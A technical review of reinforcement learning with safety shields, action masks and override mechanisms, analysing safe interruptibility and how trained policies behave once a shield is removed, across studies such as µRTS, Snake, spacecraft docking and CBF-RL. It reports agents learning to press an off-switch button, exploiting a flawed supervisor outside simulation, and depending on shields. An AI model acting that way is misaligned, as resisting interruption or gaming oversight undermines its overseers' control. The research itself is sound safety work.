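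Leike and colleagues had already found a similar split with neural networks. Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, ignored the button and drank the whisky. With Sarsa's update rule, it avoided the whisky. A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. The split depends on which later action the update assumes. Leike and colleagues attributed it to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning, but virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

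Small implementation choices can change the outcome. Rainbow's result in Off-Switch depended on one-step returns and on a code change that made it learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one. With three-step returns, which include rewards from the moves the robot actually made, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

A designer can get the right behavior in both environments by having the program record the executed action in Off-Switch and the proposed action in Whisky-Gold. Q-learning will then ignore the interruptions and account for the drunkenness. This works only when the policy affects the override solely through its choice of action in the current state.

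Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor that judged the policy by simulating it. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation while exploiting a flawed reward outside it. Accepting an interruption is also not always a sign of the intended indifference. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), one language model walked onto the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for something to collect.

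### Before and after removal

An agent's indifference to an override is useful while the override is in place. Hiding from the shield or disabling it would not raise any of the Q-learning robot's estimates, so training doesn't reinforce either behavior. Langlois and Everitt suggest choosing algorithms with this property to make agents easier to control.

But the same estimates describe a world with no shield, where F is the best route. Under the leaky shield, the robot proposes F every time and crosses the forbidden zone on one trip in ten. Once the operator removes the shield, the frozen policy crosses on every trip, because training had not taught it to avoid F and only the shield had been stopping it.

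How much this matters depends on what the reward favors. One of Langlois and Everitt's examples is a car whose supervisor stops it from driving off the road during training but is absent afterwards. If leaving the road already lowers the reward, the best policy without a supervisor stays on the road, so the developer wants a learning algorithm that ignores the supervisor. But if the supervisor instead stops the car from speeding, and speeding saves time, the best policy without a supervisor is to speed.

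An algorithm that accounts for overrides won't necessarily teach the robot restraint either. Evolution strategies made the robot propose A only because the shield's substitute, B, was poor. If the shield substituted A instead, proposing F would earn 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 points, and evolution strategies would settle on F too. If the shield also caught every proposal of F, F and A would tie at 6.

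Even a safe temporary override can leave a policy that relies on memory less able to act safely once the override ends. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, extend the modified-action MDP to simulated drones that see only part of the traffic around them. Their policies keep a running summary of past observations. During an override, someone else's maneuvers shape that summary, and the risk of collision rises after the policy regains control. Giving the network information about the interruption reduced these collisions, by 74% in the best design compared with a standard recurrent policy.

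### Actions a strict shield never lets through

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa require the program to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Only executed actions count, so repeatedly proposing an action that gets overridden isn't enough. Langlois and Everitt point out that the usual remedy, taking occasional random actions, doesn't guarantee the required visits because the override can replace those actions too. The kind of shield Alshiekh and colleagues proposed overwrites every unsafe action, so the program never executes one.

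Orseau and Armstrong faced the same difficulty, so their definition includes the cap θ. In one of their schedules, the chance that an interruption fails to take effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. With a constant of 1, the robot's shield would let F through about 2,000 times in the first million trips under this schedule, if the robot proposes F nearly every time. That is 0.2% of trips, well within a budget of 0.25 crossings per trip, but a shield that must never fail can't use such a schedule.

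With a strict shield, the theorem no longer determines the value of F. A tabular learner leaves F at its starting value, as it does under a mask. Suppose that value is 10 and the shield substitutes B. The robot proposes F, travels by B, records 3 points for B and proposes F again. It learns from occasional random choices that A is worth 6, but F is still valued at 10, so it keeps proposing F and earning 3 points a trip.

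In a neural network, the value of F also depends on what the network learned about other actions and states. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and warns that the estimates can be arbitrarily bad where there is no similar data. *For SALE* (2023) describes the value of an action missing from the data as "effectively a guess". An unshielded policy normally corrects a bad guess by trying the action, but the shield prevents this.

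The maximum in Q-learning makes the problem worse. It tends to select whichever untested action the network overrates, and the error then spreads to the values of earlier states, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for training on fixed datasets. The robot that overrates F will also overrate accepting a delivery. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports what looks like this problem on a cart-positioning task. Persistent hard interventions stalled learning when the safe controller and the learned policy steered toward different positions, and the paper suggests extrapolation errors as the cause.

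The masked DQN that Krasowski and colleagues describe takes the maximum over allowed actions only, which keeps the values of disallowed actions out of its learning targets. Because its Bellman equation then contains the mask, the proof that the solution ignores the override no longer applies.

*RECREG* (2026), a shielding method, assigns the value 0 to every blocked action, although its convergence proof still assumes infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. For the delivery robot, a value of 0 would rank F below A and B, so the policy would avoid F even without the shield. But in a task where the agent loses a point at every step, the allowed actions can have negative values, and the blocked action would then rank highest.

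In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a shield kept an agent playing Snake from ever losing by collision during training. Losing carried a 100-point penalty, but the agent never received it for a collision, so no collision lowered its estimates. Its only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could hardly have learned to recognize an impending collision even if it had experienced some. With the shield still on, the trained agent won 96 of 100 games.

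Recording the proposed action would avoid the visiting problem, since the robot can propose F any number of times. But the table would then contain the value of proposing F under the shield, which depends on the action the shield substitutes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call the result of this kind of training "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment".

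### PPO and other policy-gradient methods

Most experiments that remove a mask or shield use PPO, but the theorems do not cover PPO or any other policy-gradient method. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Markgraf and colleagues exclude PPO from their theory of safety filters because its extra modifications would need long, separate derivations.

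Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The override favored whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46 points. Evolution strategies mostly proposed the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals about evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the override, as Q-learning did, nor exploited it. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behavior to future work.

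A2C is more similar to PPO, since both are on-policy and train a policy network together with an estimate of state values, and A2C learned to press the off-switch button. Huang and Ontañón's proof about masking also suggests that PPO takes account of overrides. The masked update follows the gradient of the masked policy's return, which is lower when masks in later states block valuable actions. Training can therefore favor states where the mask removes fewer of those actions.

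The same update has a zero gradient on the masked actions themselves, so a policy trained with PPO could learn to avoid the mask without learning to avoid the actions it blocks. Other hard overrides often have a similar effect. In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) note that policy-gradient methods typically drop the gradient at overridden steps. This is partly why they built their method on SAC, which improves its policy using learned action values.

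## What policies do when the shield or mask is removed

Researchers disagree about whether a shield can be removed after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) treats the shield as disposable once training has found an optimal policy, but worth keeping if that policy has no safety guarantee of its own. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests shielding early training, then gradually removing the shield as the policy becomes safe, while *Turning Safety into Competence* never removes it.

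Four experimental studies removed a mask or shield that a policy had trained with and measured what the policy did next. Most of the apparent disagreement between their results probably comes from differences in how much reward the forbidden actions could bring, whether training continued after the removal, and how good the comparison policies were.

### Illegal selections in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón ran the simplest version of the test in µRTS, a strategy game. A worker earns 1 point for collecting a resource and 1 for returning it to base, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. They trained policies with PPO for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, using four random seeds for each, and then ran the mask-trained policies without the mask. The comparison policies in the table trained without a mask and lost 0.01 points for each invalid action. No other deduction scored higher on any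 map. An invalid selection is a command to a square with no unit that can act.

| Map | Return with mask | Return after removing mask | Invalid selections per game after removing mask | Return with penalty training | Invalid selections per game with penalty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1 | 0.02 |
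| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the smallest map, both policies learned the task, but without its mask the mask-trained policy made about 64 invalid selections per game, while the penalty-trained policy made almost none. The mask-trained policy also issued commands to units that weren't its own about 18 times per game.

Penalty-trained policies are a poor baseline on the three larger maps because they learned to select only valid units but then did almost nothing useful with them. The mask-trained policies still earned 17 to 26 points on those maps without their masks. Huang and Ontañón conclude that mask-trained policies keep some useful behavior and do much better than penalty-trained ones. This holds on the three larger maps, but on the 4×4 map the policy trained with the 0.01 penalty did better than the mask-trained one.

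The mask-trained policies had learned a good deal about where their units were. On the 24×24 map, a random choice of square finds a usable unit about 0.35% of the time. Assuming the games ran for the full 200 steps, the policy without its mask found one on about 24% of steps, roughly 70 times as often. Some of this could come from repeatedly choosing familiar squares, since each worker starts near the resources and probably stands on the same few squares repeatedly. The experiment didn't test the policies with the units in new places.

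Without the mask, even a policy with well-trained logits can make many invalid selections on a large map, because there are so many masked squares. Suppose training raises the logit of the worker's square to 5 and leaves the masked squares at 0. The worker's square then has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, against 1 for each masked square. The 4×4 map has about 14 masked squares, which together get 14/162, or 9%, of the probability (ignoring the other valid unit). The 24×24 map has about 574, which together get 80%. The measured counts don't rise steadily with map size, since the 16×16 policies made more invalid selections than the 24×24 ones, but the calculation shows why testing on a small map can overstate what a masked policy has learned.

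Invalid commands only waste steps, so the lower returns mostly reflect lost time. Zabounidis and colleagues report a sharper fall in their corridor game, from a nearly perfect 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. But as in their Craftax test, those policies ran under arbitrary predicted masks rather than with no mask.

### Snake with and without a shield

In two-player Snake, forbidden actions can help a snake win. A snake wins by eating all its apples before its opponent does, or by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes, which requires getting close and risking a collision. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* trained networks on this game with deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps. The networks' inputs included the map and both snakes' positions, which gave them the information needed to avoid collisions that the study's simpler agent lacked.

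The rewards were 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. One network trained with no shield. Another trained with a shield that blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk of collision over the next 15 steps. Two more trained with what the study calls an informed shield, one with the same 1% threshold and one with a 50% threshold. An informed shield also gives the network a reward of −100 for each blocked action.

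After training, each frozen policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

The four policies performed almost identically with the shield on. Without it, the policy trained with an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without a shield. That gap is far too large to be due to chance in the test games, although the study doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

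The shield also changed the tactics the networks learned. All three shielded policies concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples and keeping their distance. This tactic is sensible while the shield prevents collisions, but it becomes dangerous once the shield is removed.

Informing the network about blocked actions recovered 78 of the 172 lost wins with the 1% threshold and 43 with the 50% threshold. The difference between thresholds could be chance, but both informed policies still had far fewer wins than the never-shielded policy.

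The study attributes this to the penalty coming too long before the danger. The shield deducts 100 points for a turn that could lead to a collision several moves later. An unshielded network also loses points for the move that causes the crash, which is much easier to connect with the position on the board. The informed network has to learn which patterns push the shield's calculation above the threshold, without ever encountering the predicted collision.

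A fixed penalty may make this harder. Under the 1% threshold, a turn with a 2% risk of collision loses 100 points, the same as a turn into certain collision. In real play, a 2% chance of losing 100 points is an average loss of only 2 points. The 50% threshold has the opposite problem. The shield deducts nothing for a turn with a 40% risk, so the network has to learn about that risk from actual crashes.

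The study repeated the comparison on another map with more cautious rewards, which paid 30 points for an apple and nothing for winning by cutting the opponent off. Every 10,000 training steps, it tested the current policy in 1,000 games without a shield. The policies trained without a shield again earned clearly more and collided less than those trained with one. Training with the informed shield at the 1% threshold led to substantially fewer collisions than training with the ordinary shield, but the 50% threshold didn't help. So the disadvantage of shielded training doesn't come only from rewards that encourage recklessness.

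### Switching the shield off during training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a much more encouraging result. It uses six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one, a rover must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In others, an agent must escape a faster robot or find its way through a maze of traps. The shield is a mask, and a separate component gives the policy the set of states it could currently be in.

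The policies trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE. In two of the settings, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. It then either went off all at once or stayed on with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. Training continued in both cases. The gradual version lets some unsafe actions through, so training begins to include their consequences while the shield still blocks the rest.

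| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield on throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The paper's caption describes these as violations "per episode", but according to the same caption an agent can commit at most one violation in an episode, so 3,153 per episode is impossible. The numbers for learning must be counts of episodes with a violation, out of 5,000, averaged over the six tasks. On that reading, the unshielded policy broke the rule in 63% of its training episodes, and the policy whose shield was suddenly removed broke it in 47% of its 4,000 unshielded episodes.

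The number of episodes covered by the second column is less clear. Elsewhere in the paper, the agents play 10 evaluation episodes after every 100 training episodes, or 500 in total, which is too few for 1,023 violations. If the column also covers 5,000 episodes, the violation rates after learning are about 20% with no shield, 10% after sudden switch-off and 0.1% after gradual switch-off. The ratios between the settings don't depend on this guess, as long as each count covers the same number of episodes.

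Carr and colleagues don't report how fast p fell. If it fell slowly, the shield was still blocking many unsafe actions late in training, and the 27 violations during learning would be weak evidence of how the policy acts on its own. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence if p had reached 0 by then.

### Why shielded training lost in Snake and won on the grids

The Snake study froze its policies before removing the shield for the final test, whereas Carr and colleagues let theirs keep learning for up to 4,000 episodes after removing it. In most of their tasks, a violation directly deducts points, including 1,000 for stepping on a trap or getting caught by a patrol. In the others, it can end the episode before the agent reaches its reward. A policy that starts making these mistakes without the shield therefore gets plenty of feedback about them. The 502 violations came from shielded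 training followed by a long period of ordinary training, so they don't show what the shield alone had taught.

The high violation rate after the shield is suddenly switched off suggests that the agent hadn't learned enough from it. Carr and colleagues expect an agent that suddenly loses its shield to have relied on it too much and to still need to learn to avoid some unsafe actions, which fits the Snake result quite well. Their evidence mainly shows that shielded training gives later learning a better start.

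The never-shielded policies used for comparison also varied widely in strength. In Snake, the never-shielded policy won 87% of its games, but on the grids, unshielded agents often failed to learn the task. In the escape task, a random policy reaches the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In the trap maze, an unshielded random policy crashes after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one can't crash and reaches the goal after about 47 steps. In the task with patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner, where it earned −100, while the best possible policy earns 991.

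A shield can help a great deal in such tasks just by keeping the agent alive long enough to find a reward. Carr and colleagues' other results support this. When the agent could see the whole state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. A shield probably helps more where learning without one is hard, and it had less room to help in Snake.

The studies also used different learning algorithms, deep Q-learning in Snake and REINFORCE on the grids, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed. A direct test would be to freeze the grid policies at episode 1,000 and run them without the shield. Another would be to continue training the Snake policies after removing their shield. I expect these changes would bring the results much closer together.

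### Run time assurance

The broadest removal study comes from aerospace, where engineers call a shield or safety filter run time assurance. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each combination of settings. They ran every final policy 100 times with run time assurance on and 100 times with it off, and found that agents sometimes become dependent on it.

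In the main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from another and has to come within 20 meters while moving slower than 0.2 meters per second. The assurance enforces a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft gets closer. The table gives results for PPO on a two-dimensional version of the task. Here the assurance simulates a backup controller and hands over to it when the policy's command would make a safe recovery impossible. A violation is a step on which the spacecraft breaks a speed limit.

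| Training | Docked, assurance on | Docked, assurance off | Violations per run, assurance off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No assurance, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Assurance, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Assurance, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Assurance, executed action recorded | 2% | 0% | 90 |

The policy trained with assurance and no penalty docked on 92% of runs with the assurance on and 34% with it off. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports a similar result for robot navigation, where a policy trained with only a filter "degrades markedly without it".

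But this drop doesn't show that training with assurance caused the problem. In Hamilton and colleagues' table, the policy that trained with neither assurance nor a penalty also did worse without assurance, falling from 73% to 27%, and it committed about as many violations per run as the policy that trained with assurance. This contradicts their claim that only agents trained with assurance can become dependent on it, which they define as performing significantly worse without it. The policy that did well without assurance was the one penalized for violations during training.

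#### Docking successfully while speeding

Success rates alone can also make a policy look safer than it is. With another version of the assurance, which checks a precomputed safe region, the unpenalized policy docked almost as often with the assurance off (83% of runs) as with it on (85%). But with it off, the policy broke a speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, or about two thirds.

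The unpenalized policy's training reward had no penalty for going too fast, and the policy probably sped because docking sooner earned more discounted reward. The penalized policy under the same assurance docked 89% of the time with only about one violation per run, but it took around 700 steps. PPO's discount factor in this task was about 0.9886, which makes the docking bonus worth roughly 200 times as much after 230 steps as after 700.

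The size of the penalty seems to explain why penalizing interventions worked so much better here than in the table. Training deducted 0.001 points for an intervention but at least 0.1 for a step over the speed limit. The average returns suggest that the simulated-backup version kept the two-dimensional spacecraft under the limit, so the policy lost only 0.001 points per intervention. At that rate, 137 interventions deducted less than 0.14 points, compared with a docking bonus of 1. With the precomputed safe region, the unpenalized policy's returns imply a loss of about 0.1 points per intervention, so the spacecraft was evidently still exceeding the limit. Training with the penalty reduced interventions to about one per run.

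The three-dimensional version fits this pattern. With the simulated backup, the unpenalized policy docked 50% of the time with assurance and 44% without it, and committed 152 violations per run when the assurance was off. The penalized policy docked 89% of the time with assurance and 92% without it, and committed about one violation per run when the assurance was off. Here too, the unpenalized policy's returns imply that it incurred the larger charge.

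Hamilton and colleagues also tested filters that make the smallest safe correction, and these often left the policy dependent on them. On the two-dimensional task with a precomputed safe region, the penalized policy needed 199 corrections per run. With the filter off, it still docked 80% of the time, but with 153 violations. In one three-dimensional setting, a filter changed the action on practically every step, and policies trained with it never docked without it. That filter was a bad one, since turning it on cut the docking rate of a policy trained with a penalty and no filter from 80% to 3%.

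#### When removal made no difference

The same study included a task in which removing the assurance did no harm. A controller had to keep a pendulum within about one radian of upright, and the reward was already highest when the pendulum was upright. PPO policies trained with assurance, with or without an intervention penalty, kept the pendulum within the limit on every test run. When the assurance was on, neither these policies nor the policy trained without it needed any interventions.

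The exception was PPO trained on records of the executed action. With the assurance on, it kept the pendulum up for the full 200 steps but needed about 28 interventions per run. With the assurance off, the pendulum left the safe region after an average of 65 steps. One would expect this because PPO is an on-policy algorithm, and the records included actions that its policy didn't choose.

Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with the off-policy SAC. Their docking results are weak evidence for a difference, because SAC rarely docked under any setting and its success rate had little room to fall. SAC's violations did rise when the assurance was turned off. In the two-dimensional task with the simulated backup, a SAC policy trained with assurance but no penalty needed about 46 interventions per run with the assurance on and committed 357 violations with it off. But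 a SAC policy trained without assurance changed by nearly as much, from 40 interventions to 312 violations.

### What causes the failures

The best evidence that a network's scores for blocked actions stay untrained comes from µRTS. Invalid actions earn no reward there, yet policies trained with a mask chose between 64 and 165 of them per game once the mask was removed, while a penalty of only 0.01 almost eliminated them. The improvement from informed shields in Snake also supports this, because the shield's penalty gives the network information about blocked turns that it would otherwise never receive.

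Unvisited states probably explain some of what remains. An informed shield penalizes the Snake network for choosing a dangerous turn, but always substitutes a safe one. The policy therefore gets little practice at recovering from a dangerous turn if it makes one after the shield is removed. The survey of safe reinforcement learning also warns that a shielded agent never experiences parts of the state space. However, the Snake results fit the study's own explanation about delayed danger equally well. Training a policy with an informed shield, but starting some episodes just after a dangerous turn, could help separate the two explanations.

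The docking results are the clearest example of what happens when forbidden behavior still earns more reward. Policies that received no penalty for speeding sped whether or not they had trained with assurance. Carr and colleagues found a similar incentive in their rover task, where an unshielded rover could outperform a shielded one in very short episodes by risking an empty battery, because the shield kept sending the other rover back to recharge.

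This also limits what gradually switching off the shield can do. It worked on the grids because unsafe actions tended to lose reward, so the policy learned to avoid them when the shield let a few through. But the delivery robot's route F, which crosses the forbidden zone, earns more reward than the alternatives. If a fading shield replaces F with A, F becomes the better proposal as soon as the shield occasionally misses it, as with the leaky shield. If the shield replaces F with B, F becomes the better proposal once the shield catches fewer than 4 in 7 attempts. Fading the shield out would then teach the robot to take F.

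## Charging the policy for attempts that are blocked

Engineers can leave a shield on during training and also deduct points whenever it steps in. The shield still stops the forbidden action, and even a very small deduction can make proposing that action worse than proposing an allowed one. Suppose the shield replaces the delivery robot's route F with A, and the robot loses c points for the attempt. Proposing F then earns 6 − c and proposing A earns 6, so A is the better proposal for any c above zero. With no shield, F would earn 10 − c, so the deduction would have to exceed 4 to make A better.

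A small deduction works because the shield withholds the extra reward for crossing the zone. A leaky shield withholds only some of it. If a share q of attempts gets through and the robot pays c for each of the others, proposing F earns on average

10q + (1 − q)(6 − c).

This is below 6 only if c exceeds 4q / (1 − q). The charge must exceed about 0.44 points for a shield that misses one attempt in ten, 4 points for one that misses half, and 36 points for one that misses nine in ten. Anyone who fades out a shield while charging only for blocked attempts would have to keep raising the charge, or also start charging for attempts that get through.

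Under a strict shield, a charge of 1 point would teach the robot to take A, and if its policy were then frozen, it would keep taking A after the shield was removed. But if training resumed without the shield, F would earn 9 points even with the charge, and the robot would eventually learn to take it.

### Charging for the size of the correction

With continuous actions, the charge can depend on how far the filter had to move the proposal. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract the squared distance:

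r′ = r − α‖u − u_safe‖²

Here r is the task reward, u is the proposed action, u_safe is the action the filter executes, and α scales the penalty. If the sharpest safe turn is 20 degrees, proposing 25 degrees reduces the reward by 25α and proposing 30 reduces it by 100α. Without the penalty, both proposals would earn the same reward as proposing 20 degrees.

An optimal policy under this reward never needs correcting. If a policy proposes 30 degrees in some state and the filter changes it to 20, the policy could propose 20 itself. The task reward and the next state would stay the same, but the penalty of 100α would disappear, so the original policy wasn't optimal. This argument holds for any α above zero and in every state the policy reaches, as long as the filter doesn't change safe actions. If a policy never needs correcting from its usual starting points, removing the filter doesn't change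 what it does from those points.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument too, but they warn that α affects the result in practice and that the trained policy isn't guaranteed to propose safe actions. One reason is that trained policies are only nearly optimal. If α is tiny, a policy that overshoots every turn loses almost no reward, and the penalty can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. Squaring the distance also shrinks the penalty for small overshoots, from α at 1 degree to 0.01α at 0.1 degrees. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the unsquared distance instead, so each further degree adds the same penalty.

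Exploration complicates this further, because most policies vary their actions randomly during training. A policy that aims for the 20-degree limit will overshoot about half the time. It can reduce the charge by aiming a little inside the limit, which may lower its task reward.

Markgraf and colleagues show that without a penalty, a perfectly accurate estimate of the proposals' values is flat in the direction straight out from the limit, so the policy has no slope to follow. In their drone-balancing example, the policy's proposals never reached the safe set in 50 updates, and even the filtered action wasn't the best safe one. Penalizing the correction adds a slope that leads back to the limit. They note that an inaccurate value estimate can have a useful slope by accident, so the problem may be milder in practice. They also cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better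 than constant ones.

Some methods build the filter into the policy as its last layer and train the network through it. Deducting from the reward doesn't solve the problem for these methods. When a proposed action beyond the limit moves straight outward, the layer's output doesn't change, so the gradient in that direction is zero whatever the reward. Researchers using these methods typically add the distance between the proposed and filtered actions to the policy's training loss.

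When the filter is outside the policy, the penalty must apply to the action the policy proposed. For this reason, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* records proposed and executed actions separately, training the policy on its unfiltered proposals and a model of the environment on the executed actions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey use the blocked actions to train a second policy, storing each action with a penalty. The main policy then imitates the second one in the states where the shield intervened. They worry that penalties for failures alone can drive a policy away from good routes that pass close to danger. Compared with PPO with a penalty for violations, their method cut the share of training episodes that ended in a violation from 42% to 24% on a moon-landing task, but only from 54% to 51%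 on a pole-balancing task. The shield stayed on throughout, so these figures don't show how the policy behaves without it.

### Control barrier functions

*CBF-RL* combines a filter with a charge so that the robot can later run without the filter. The filter uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the robot is from danger. It is positive in safe positions, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot moving among round obstacles, h can be the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle or wall. If the robot moves with velocity v, the safety condition is

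∇h · v ≥ −k h.

The gradient ∇h points in the direction h grows fastest, so the left side is the rate at which the gap grows or shrinks. The constant k is positive. The function h counts as a control barrier function only if, at every position, the robot has at least one velocity that meets the condition. With k equal to 1 per second, a robot 2 meters from a wall may approach it at up to 2 meters per second, a robot half a meter away at up to 0.5 meters per second, and the limit falls to zero at the wall.

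The filter picks the velocity closest to the proposed one that meets the condition. Since the condition is a single linear inequality, a formula gives the answer, and the program doesn't have to solve an optimization problem at every training step. A proposal that already meets the condition passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter outputs

v_safe = v + ∇h (−k h − ∇h · v) / ‖∇h‖².

Suppose a wall is half a meter ahead, k is 1, and the robot's proposed velocity is 2 meters per second forward and 1 sideways. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

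The condition keeps a continuously moving robot safe, but simulators advance time in small steps, so a small error remains. *CBF-RL* proves a bound on this error that tightens as the time step shrinks. Its humanoid simulations use 5-millisecond steps.

In the navigation task, the added reward term is

r_cbf = 100 × [min(∇h · v + k h, 0) + exp(−4‖v − v_safe‖²) − 1],

where v is the proposed velocity. The first part charges for any shortfall on the safety condition, and the exponential part charges for the distance between the proposed and filtered velocities. Since ∇h has length 1 in this task, both parts depend only on the size of the filter's correction. A correction of 0.5 costs about 113 points, while a full-speed step toward the goal earns about 20.

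### CBF-RL with and without its filter

*CBF-RL* trained four policies to steer a simple robot across a two-dimensional area with randomly placed starts, goals and obstacles, then tested them in 1,000 random environments. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal and failed if it hit an obstacle or wall.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no charge | not reported | 51.4% |
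| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Charge only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and charge | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without its filter, the filter-only policy did worse than the policy trained with neither a filter nor a charge. The unprotected policy lost a point whenever it crashed, so it could learn to avoid obstacles, while the filter prevented the crashes from which the filter-only policy could have learned the same thing. The filter may also have done much of the steering. It removes only the part of the velocity that points toward an obstacle, so a policy can often head straight for the goal and the filter will slide it around whatever is in the way. That would explain why the policy scored nearly perfectly with the filter but poorly without it.

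Penalizing blocked attempts raised success without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%. About one run in 14 still failed, compared with one in 100 when the filter was on. The paper describes these policies as having internalized safety, which is true of most of their behavior but evidently not all.

### What the filter adds to the charge

Training with the charge alone did almost as well, at 91.9%. Chance would typically produce a gap larger than this 0.8 points between two sets of 1,000 tests, so the undisturbed experiment gives little evidence that blocking helped the policy internalize the limit.

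There is some evidence for a benefit when the robot's movements are noisy. The team added random disturbances to the velocity, with a typical size of 20% of the maximum speed. Without a filter at test time, the policy trained with both methods succeeded in 91.7% of environments, against 87.6% for the charge-only policy. The choice of test environments can't explain a gap this large, but one lucky or unlucky training run could, because the team gives only one figure per method and no measure of variation between training runs.

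The charge-only policy also benefits from the filter's calculations. The formula for the charge contains v_safe, so the program has to compute each correction even if it doesn't apply it. In this comparison, blocking the actions added little once the reward reflected how far each proposal was from a safe one. That doesn't show that a cruder penalty, such as a fixed deduction for crashing, would do as well.

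The filter helped most clearly during training, when both filtered policies avoided violations and converged faster than the other two. Hamilton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their spacecraft and pendulum experiments. They rank penalizing violations without run time assurance as the most effective setup overall, but recommend run time assurance with a penalty for interventions if training itself has to be safe.

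Blocking should also lower the charge a policy needs, as it does for the delivery robot, but the navigation experiment used a charge of 100, which is so large that this effect could hardly show up. Repeating the experiment with charges of 1, 5 and 20 would better test what the filter contributes.

The team also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter, partly because noisy position estimates make filters unreliable on real hardware. The robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed 0.3-meter steps, where a policy trained without the method's additions stumbled. The team didn't test a charge-only policy on the robot, so these trials don't show how much the filter and the charge each contributed.

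### Task performance and safety on a simulated drone

Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the size by a factor of 1,000. Their simulated drone has 5 seconds to fly a figure-eight and earns up to 1 point on each of 250 steps for staying close to a moving target. The permitted area is 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path exactly breaks the rules. The task is therefore a better model of violations that increase reward than one where the safest behavior also earns the most.

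The filter simulates the next 20 steps and makes the smallest change to the action that leaves the drone a safe way to continue. The filtered policies trained with PPO under this filter, incurred the squared-distance charge, and started each episode from a state the filter had checked. The comparison policies trained without the filter, the charge or the checked starting states, though some lost a fixed amount of reward for each step outside the limits. Each setting used five training runs, and each final policy flew from 100 starting points. The returns below exclude all charges.

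| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no charge | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, 1 per violation | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, changing α from 0.1 to 10 made little difference. Without the filter, the policies trained with the two smaller charges could barely fly the course. A return of 11.2 corresponds to staying about 1.25 meters from the target throughout, and 210.7 to about 0.3 meters. In theory, any positive α makes corrected proposals suboptimal, but the policy trained with α = 1 still depended almost completely on its filter. The useful values of α also depend on the task and the units of the actions, so other projects can't simply copy α = 10.

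Even at α = 10, returns varied more without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50 compared with 14 when it was on. Since no flight can earn more than 250 points, so wide a spread suggests that some unfiltered flights earned far less than the average. At α = 100, the standard deviation without the filter fell to 19, but the average return fell too.

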